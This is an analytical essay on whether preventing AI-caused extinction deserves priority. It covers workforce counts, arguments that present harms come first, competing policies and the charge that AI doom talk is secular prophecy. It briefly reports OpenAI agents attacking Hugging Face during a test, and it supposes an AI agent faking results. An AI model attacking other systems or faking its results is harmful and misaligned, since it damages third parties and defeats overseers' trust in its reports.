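80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. It considers this too low because the count includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Its own estimate, from February 2026, is a few thousand. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000. Both AI figures predate the summer of 2026, when the subject drew far more attention, but concern among senators and journalists does not increase the number of people who know how to align a model.

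A newcomer adds about 0.09% to the effort if the field has 1,100 people but only 0.025% if it has 4,000, so the same person looks 3.6 times as useful on the lower count.

Tractability is the weakest part of the case. 80,000 Hours is optimistic because people choose how to design and use AI, and so have some influence over the outcome. That is a good reason to think people could prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that 1% more researchers would make one noticeably less likely. If the extra researchers would make no difference, tractability is zero and so is the product, however much is at stake. 80,000 Hours also concedes that uncertainty about how fast AI will change the world makes the problem harder to weigh against others, such as factory farming. It still thinks a 10% chance of rapid change is enough to justify preparing.

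### A priority, the top priority or an overriding one

The 2023 statement on extinction said only that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government can have several such priorities, just as it pays for both hospitals and a fire service.

80,000 Hours ranks AI first among problems to work on, mainly as advice about where more people could do the most good. This doesn't mean that everyone should work on it, because each additional person adds less, and eventually another problem becomes the better choice.

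David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks that AI could surpass people at everything in roughly five years and that human extinction "could be more likely than not". He calls preventing it "an overriding priority", since all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. In his view, only an international ban on developing more powerful AI would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

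Krueger was answering a question about how societies can become more resilient to AI, and in that context he has a point, since retraining workers for jobs in 2040 is useless if nobody will be alive then. But his argument goes too far as a general principle. A vaccine that saves a child this year is worth giving even if humanity later dies out, because the child gains years of life. The same principle would also make preventing asteroid impacts the top priority in every budget.

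His probability estimate supports his conclusion much better than his principle does. If extinction within a few years is more likely than not, nearly every other long-term project will probably fail, and AI should be the first priority by almost any measure. If the probability were 1%, the risk would still justify spending a great deal of money, but it would have to compete with other causes for funding.

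### The case for present harms first

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (cited in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about risk assessment). Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that alignment is a major unsolved problem and that building superintelligence without solving it would be extremely risky. But it argues that money and attention are limited, so policymakers and researchers should spend most of both on more urgent risks and turn to existential ones as AI approaches general intelligence.

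In July 2025, Brookings thought there was plenty of time, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of a normal human technician. That claim was questionable then, and METR's assessment of Anthropic has since made it untenable. Anyone who accepted this reasoning should therefore give the danger much more attention now.

Other reasons for putting present harms first don't depend on how fast AI improves. People who are suffering now can describe what happened to them, and researchers can see whether a remedy helps. Someone who works on superintelligence gets much less of this feedback and could spend a whole career on a method that will fail.

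The choice also raises a question of fairness. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for treating existential risk as the most important risk, and points to the damage misinformation did in Kenya even before today's language models. Extinction would kill Kenyans too, so they have as much reason as anyone to want to prevent it. But people in poorer countries have had little say in which dangers the world tackles first, and they may lose most if a slowdown in AI development delays cheap medical advice or better schools.

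### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best argument against emergency measures comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories take much longer to reorganise around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control during this time through audits, monitoring and limits on what an AI may do, even if its alignment is imperfect.

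They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harm that nobody predicted or prevented. For example, a model asked to write a friendly message to a customer often cannot detect whether the sender is a thief, so safeguards in the model are a poor way to stop email fraud. Email filters and bank checks work better, and they work whichever model the thief used. Similarly, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger computer security are useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

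Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers. They think this would be hard to enforce and, if it worked, would make everyone depend on a few companies, so one fault could affect the whole world at once. Enforcing a worldwide ban would also require someone to have the power to find and close secret data centres. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence with a similar exception could give the exempt governments more power than any ruler has ever had.

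Their argument is convincing about hospitals but less so about AI companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had sold the main model involved to anyone, and customers' caution can't prevent an accident like that. An intelligence explosion would also begin inside a company, which can start using a new model on the day its training ends. Resilience would not help after extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

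A made-up example shows how someone might choose between the two policies. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| | AI is a normal technology | Superintelligence would be deadly |
|---|---|---|
| **Resilience only** | 1 | 100 |
| **Ban on superintelligence** | 10 | 20 |

Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence would be deadly. The ban has the lower expected loss if

20*p* + 10(1 − *p*) < 100*p* + 1(1 − *p*),

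which is true when *p* is above about 10%. Now suppose that enforcing the ban would put dangerous power in somebody's hands, which adds 30 to both losses in the bottom row. The ban is then better only if *p* is above about 44%. Two people who agree about AI can therefore disagree about a ban because one of them trusts governments more.

But power may also become concentrated without a ban. The experts in the Council's survey listed regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, among their top concerns. A government can also combine the two policies by improving computer security and signing a treaty.

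### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many critics think warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in how sensational they were.

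The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

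In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, because human extinction would be worse than losing a job. Perhaps they took "impact" to mean something like present importance, so the ratings are a rough guide to what people believe.

Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong.

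The experiments measured opinions in the first half of 2024, just after people had read a few headlines. The second experiment also asked about support for AI policies, but a voter's support does not guarantee a law. People can become more worried about extinction and present harms at the same time, but money and time are limited. A foundation that gives a million dollars to alignment research cannot give the same money to victims of deepfakes, and a parliamentary committee that spends its spring on superintelligence has less time for hiring software. To find out whether the warnings have drawn money and time away from present harms, researchers would have to compare budgets, hearings and laws before and after the warnings became prominent.

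Bernie Sanders, a left-wing American senator, has at least campaigned on both present harms and extinction risk. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies, citing threats to jobs, privacy and mental health, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Less than three months later he proposed a ban on superintelligence. But one senator's bills are weak evidence about whether the two causes compete for funding, because a bill doesn't redirect any money unless it passes.

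### Where the two agendas meet and where they conflict

Testing, audits and incident reports help address both present harms and the risk of extinction. For example, a bank needs to know if its AI agent fakes results, and a test that shows this may also reveal a fault that would be deadly in a far more powerful agent. Brookings similarly expects that work on today's misaligned models might provide clues about the more distant danger.

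Some proposals attract both groups for different reasons. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted time to create strong federal safeguards during an energy crisis. People worried about electricity bills and people worried about extinction could both support the pause, although they might disagree about when to end it.

The sharpest conflict is over who should have powerful AI. If a company publishes a model for anyone to run, outsiders can check it for bias, and small businesses and poor countries can use it without asking permission. But nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Pools of that size would be far too small to train the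 most advanced models, so this request, unlike one for an equal share of computing power, is compatible with strict limits on training them.

### Three responses in 2026

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

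The bill also covers more immediate dangers by forbidding systems that can deceive people or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its main weakness is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, this might already cover some models on sale, and it sets a far lower bar than being much better than the best humans at nearly everything. Their summary also doesn't specify whether the ban on development by any "person or entity" applies to the armed forces, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about concentrated power.

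Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Voters are less divided than Congress. In the Data for Progress poll, taken two weeks before the bill was unveiled, 63% of Republicans supported the idea, according to Common Dreams. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

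President Trump chose a much milder course. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies agreed to external as well as internal audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

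Outside auditors could be more useful than Basu's summary suggests, because they could quickly expose a company that broke a promise to hold back. But these companies have made no such promise, and auditors who check whether a company follows its own rules cannot make those rules strict enough. A few days before the signing, Casar objected that letting companies set safety commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The accord may still become stricter, because the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine.

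The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants rules that cover every country. In September he said that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He named runaway AI, climate change and deepening inequality as existential threats. The list shows that he sees AI as one priority among several, though inequality is not existential in the sense of a permanent loss for all humanity.

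At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he spoke to the Security Council about common safety baselines for the most advanced AI, as well as about autonomous weapons and AI-generated falsehoods (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He evidently saw no need to choose between present and future dangers, though a treaty can't cover as many issues as a speech can.

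A year is a very short time, but governments negotiated the UN climate convention in about fifteen months, partly because it set no binding limits on emissions. The experts in the Council's survey thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely source of binding rules on AI. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

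## Whether the argument is religious prophecy in secular form

Ancient Jewish and Christian writers described how God would soon end the present world, defeat evil and give good people a better one. Some critics think that warnings about AI retell this story with a machine in God's place. Others object that people have predicted the end of the world many times and it has never come.

### What scholars have compared

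Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about robots and AI. The writers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies so that they can live there. In the AI version, the present world is flawed because human bodies learn slowly and die, and people will escape it by copying their minds into machines and living forever in a virtual world.

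Geraci, a scholar of religion, took most of his examples from Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds that they gave evolution the role of God's plan because they thought it would inevitably lead to superintelligent machines. They also expected to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. When AP News asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

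These predictions are hopes, not warnings, and Geraci leaves open whether they are accurate. Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) applies the comparison to the warnings themselves. It describes a pattern with six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the suffering includes mass unemployment, and the rescuer is whoever solves alignment. But the pattern is so loose that it would also fit a true warning. Thelot's example of a non-religious rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment, and a warning from an astronomer who had really seen an asteroid coming would fit most of the stages.

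Moynihan compares the difference between an unaligned superintelligence and an aligned one to a distinction made by some medieval theologians, such as William of Ockham. They distinguished what an all-powerful God could do if nothing limited him from what God actually does within a moral and natural order. Moynihan also sees an early version of the dispute between people who want to slow AI down and "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly, because it seemed to mean the end of human life. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a medieval movement, rejected moral rules to become divine sooner.

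The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are much more hostile. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements' aims differ, but they share the idea that technology and careful reasoning could transform humanity and its future. Torres and Gebru trace them back to twentieth-century eugenics and treat the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper. Torres grew up evangelical and later became a transhumanist, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

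The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL idea is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that the idea groups Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, grants that the two share some unusual assumptions, such as that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan argues that a medieval peasant would also notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common, and would be wrong to conclude that they were one party.

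### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Many of the warnings do describe the end as close. Paul Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover within three years, and Jacob Coxon wrote that people building AI think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. A fairly small group also believes it can see what most people can't. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half "is driving humanity extinct". The physicist Max Tegmark compares the heads of the four big American AI companies to prophets, each preaching that AI is so dangerous that only he can be trusted to build it.

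The argument also resembles religious prophecy in presenting a choice between salvation and ruin. In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, it either kills everyone or lets people live for about 1,400 years. Moynihan thinks that Christianity taught people to expect a perfect end to history, and that hopes for aligned AI may now be taking the place of that expectation. People who expect paradise will accept a larger risk to reach it, so the comparison is a good reason to examine the promised benefits as carefully as the dangers.

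People can fear that AI will cause human extinction without believing that it will create a paradise. Tegmark, for example, helped to organise the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he told AP News that the scientific case for merging with machines is "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife".

Human extinction from AI would also serve no moral purpose. An AI that killed everyone to use their land would not be judging them the way God judges people in the Book of Revelation.

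Another difference is that people who warn about AI have changed their minds about it. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, was good and that people should help bring it about. Within a few years he had begun to worry that it might destroy humanity. Carlsmith later raised his estimate of the risk, while the average estimate in the AI Impacts surveys fell.

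Religious groups revise their predictions too, but often in a way that protects the belief. The Millerites, an American Christian movement, expected Christ to return by March 1844 and then on 22 October of that year. When he didn't come, some decided that the date had been right but that the event had happened in heaven, a claim nobody could check.

Most people who warn of an AI disaster want to prevent it, whereas Christians who expect the Second Coming don't campaign to stop it. But a prophesied disaster can also be averted. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. Repentance works in that story because God controls the destruction and can be persuaded to show mercy. An agreement to limit AI chips would have to work by making dangerous AI harder to build.

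The comparison to religious prophecy fits much better when people welcome the end of humanity. In the Truthdig essay *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who called succession to AI "inevitable" and said people should embrace it even though AI "could displace us from existence".

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

A likeness to religion might explain why people believe that AI could end humanity without being a reason to think they are wrong. Thelot moves directly from the similarities to the conclusion that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student essay, is more cautious. Its author is 95% sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble religious stories and that this should make them less credible, but doesn't know by how much.

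Someone might worry about AI because of a religious childhood and still be right about it. Similarly, a man might see a film about a gas explosion and become afraid that his boiler is leaking. The film explains his fear, but he has to check the boiler to find out whether it leaks.

Historians have argued about this kind of reasoning before. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith claimed that the modern belief in progress was only Christian hope in a secular form, and so could not rightly be presented as rational. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the belief arose because the end promised by Christianity kept failing to arrive, which let people see history as something they made themselves. He added that people then expected too much of progress, because Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to everything. Moynihan thinks old religious expectations may similarly distort how people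 talk about extinction from AI, but he insists that the risks can still be real.

The origin of a belief matters when the belief itself is the evidence. If some people would warn of an AI apocalypse whether or not there was any danger, their warnings aren't evidence of danger. Discounting them removes a reason to believe in the danger but doesn't add a reason to doubt it. The religious explanation could weaken the evidence from surveys and public statements, but it doesn't affect the evidence from what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

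It is also unclear how much religion explains these fears. Ben Landau-Taylor points out in Palladium that during the Industrial Revolution, when Europe was far more Christian than it is now, ordinary people did not fear that technology would destroy civilisation. That fear became common only after the First World War, which suggests that weapons such as machine guns did more to cause it than biblical prophecy did. But Geraci describes Shinto priests performing rituals to welcome industrial robots into Japanese factories, so religion may well affect how a society feels about machines.

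Someone can accept the comparison with religion and still fear extinction. Torres calls the movement a secular religion but also thinks the race to build superintelligence will end in human extinction, and wants people to resist it as urgently as they would "a killer asteroid". In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that "doomers" and accelerationists differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everybody. The history of religion can't settle that factual disagreement.

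Critics also use the comparison to argue that the belief is dangerous. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a man who had worried online about extinction from AI. Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Yudkowsky and most other people in AI safety condemned the attack. Critics can fairly ask whether frightening predictions make violence more likely, but a true prediction could do so as easily as a false one.

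### The record of failed predictions

A better objection is that earlier predictions of doom failed, so this one probably will too. Landau-Taylor gives many examples. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin expected air power to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy whole cities, but the war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, but food has since become more plentiful.

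Landau-Taylor sees a pattern in these cases. Careful thinkers show that a disaster is possible in principle, activists and journalists turn this into a vivid story in which it happens soon, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. He accepts that this pattern doesn't prove the next prediction false, that technology has become more destructive, and that each prediction deserves its own examination.

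The record of failed predictions is less reassuring about extinction because only survivors can read it. Suppose people on each of 1,000 planets faced ten threats in turn, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. People would survive on about 349 of the planets. If each threat instead had a 0.1% chance, they would survive on about 990. Historians on the surviving planets in both groups would report the same thing, that ten predictions of extinction had failed.

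The record of failed predictions still has some value, though philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own survival as evidence. A surviving planet picked at random has a 74% chance of being one of the safer ones, compared with 50% before any planet faced a threat. Survivorship also can't explain most of the failed predictions, because they were about collapse rather than extinction.

A warning that a disaster will happen unless people act has not failed if they act and the disaster doesn't happen. Governments heeded the warning about the ozone layer, for example, and phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging it. Landau-Taylor counts smog and acid rain among the problems that industrial societies solved, largely because wealthy countries made companies clean up.

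This excuse is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm. One check is whether the harm had begun to appear before people acted. Ehrlich's prediction of famine can't be defended this way, but the warning about the ozone layer was clearly about something real, because scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed on a treaty.

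False alarms should still make people trust the next alarm less, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose someone thinks that warnings of technological catastrophe are equally likely to be a fairly reliable type of forecast, of which 20% come true, or an unreliable type, of which 1% do. Before looking at the record, they should give a new warning a 10.5% chance of coming true. They then learn that five earlier warnings failed. The chance of five failures is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if the type is reliable and 0.99⁵, or about 95%, if it isn't. The chance that it is reliable therefore falls from 50% to

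0.33 / (0.33 + 0.95) ≈ 26%,

and the chance that the new warning comes true falls to

0.26 × 20% + 0.74 × 1% ≈ 6%.

If people prevented two of the five disasters, only three failures count, and the answer is about 7.6%. If there were twenty real failures, it is about 1.3%.

So the record matters, but evidence about AI itself can easily matter more. If someone gives the warning a 6% chance of being true, evidence that is three times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false raises that chance to about 16%. The result also depends on which past predictions are counted. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, most of them religious. Counting them all would make almost any warning look absurd, including the one about the ozone layer. A reply in *The AI Messiah*, a forum discussion of the comparison with religion, argues that a superficial resemblance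 to other people's beliefs is not enough reason to distrust an argument.

Landau-Taylor's sharpest criticism is that, without the graphs and invented scenarios, the argument is just a group of experts who feel that the end is near. This was a fair description of many forecasts when he published it in April 2026. Since then, METR has measured how fast AI research is speeding up inside one company, and investigators have documented a real attack by AI agents. His criticism still applies to later steps in the argument, such as how often a takeover would lead to extinction, for which there are only guesses.

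### How to tell a warning from a prophecy

Someone who warns of a danger can say in advance what evidence would change their mind. If the danger is extinction, that evidence has to be something that could appear before the disaster, because nobody would be left to check afterwards.

Dates make a prediction a little easier to test. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, took its title from the year its authors thought most likely for human-level AI, though their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. If 2040 comes without such AI, they will have been wrong about the timing. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates. This may be honest, because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, but it means that he can't be proved wrong by a year passing without it. He therefore has more reason to name other evidence that would count against his theory, especially since Barnett and colleagues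 already accuse him of holding one that nothing could refute.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%. They could promise to lower it to 10% if, by the end of 2028, AI agents with impossible tasks stop and report them at least 999 times in 1,000, even in tests they can't recognise. They must then also be prepared to raise it if the agents fail. If they think success and failure are equally likely, failure should take them to 30%, because the average of 10% and 30% is the 20% they started with. If they are already 90% sure that the agents will fail, failure should take them only to about 21%, since

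0.9 × 21.1% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 20%.

Pessimists who expect bad news should change their views only slightly when it comes, and much more when the news is good. Someone who expected every incident but still becomes more certain of doom after each one is reading the news the way a religious believer reads signs of the end of the world.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. LeCun's prediction that language models will "never" reach humanlike intelligence has no date either, and he said he had "zero concerns" after the incidents of summer 2026. He could make his view easier to test by describing an incident, short of a catastrophe, that would worry him.
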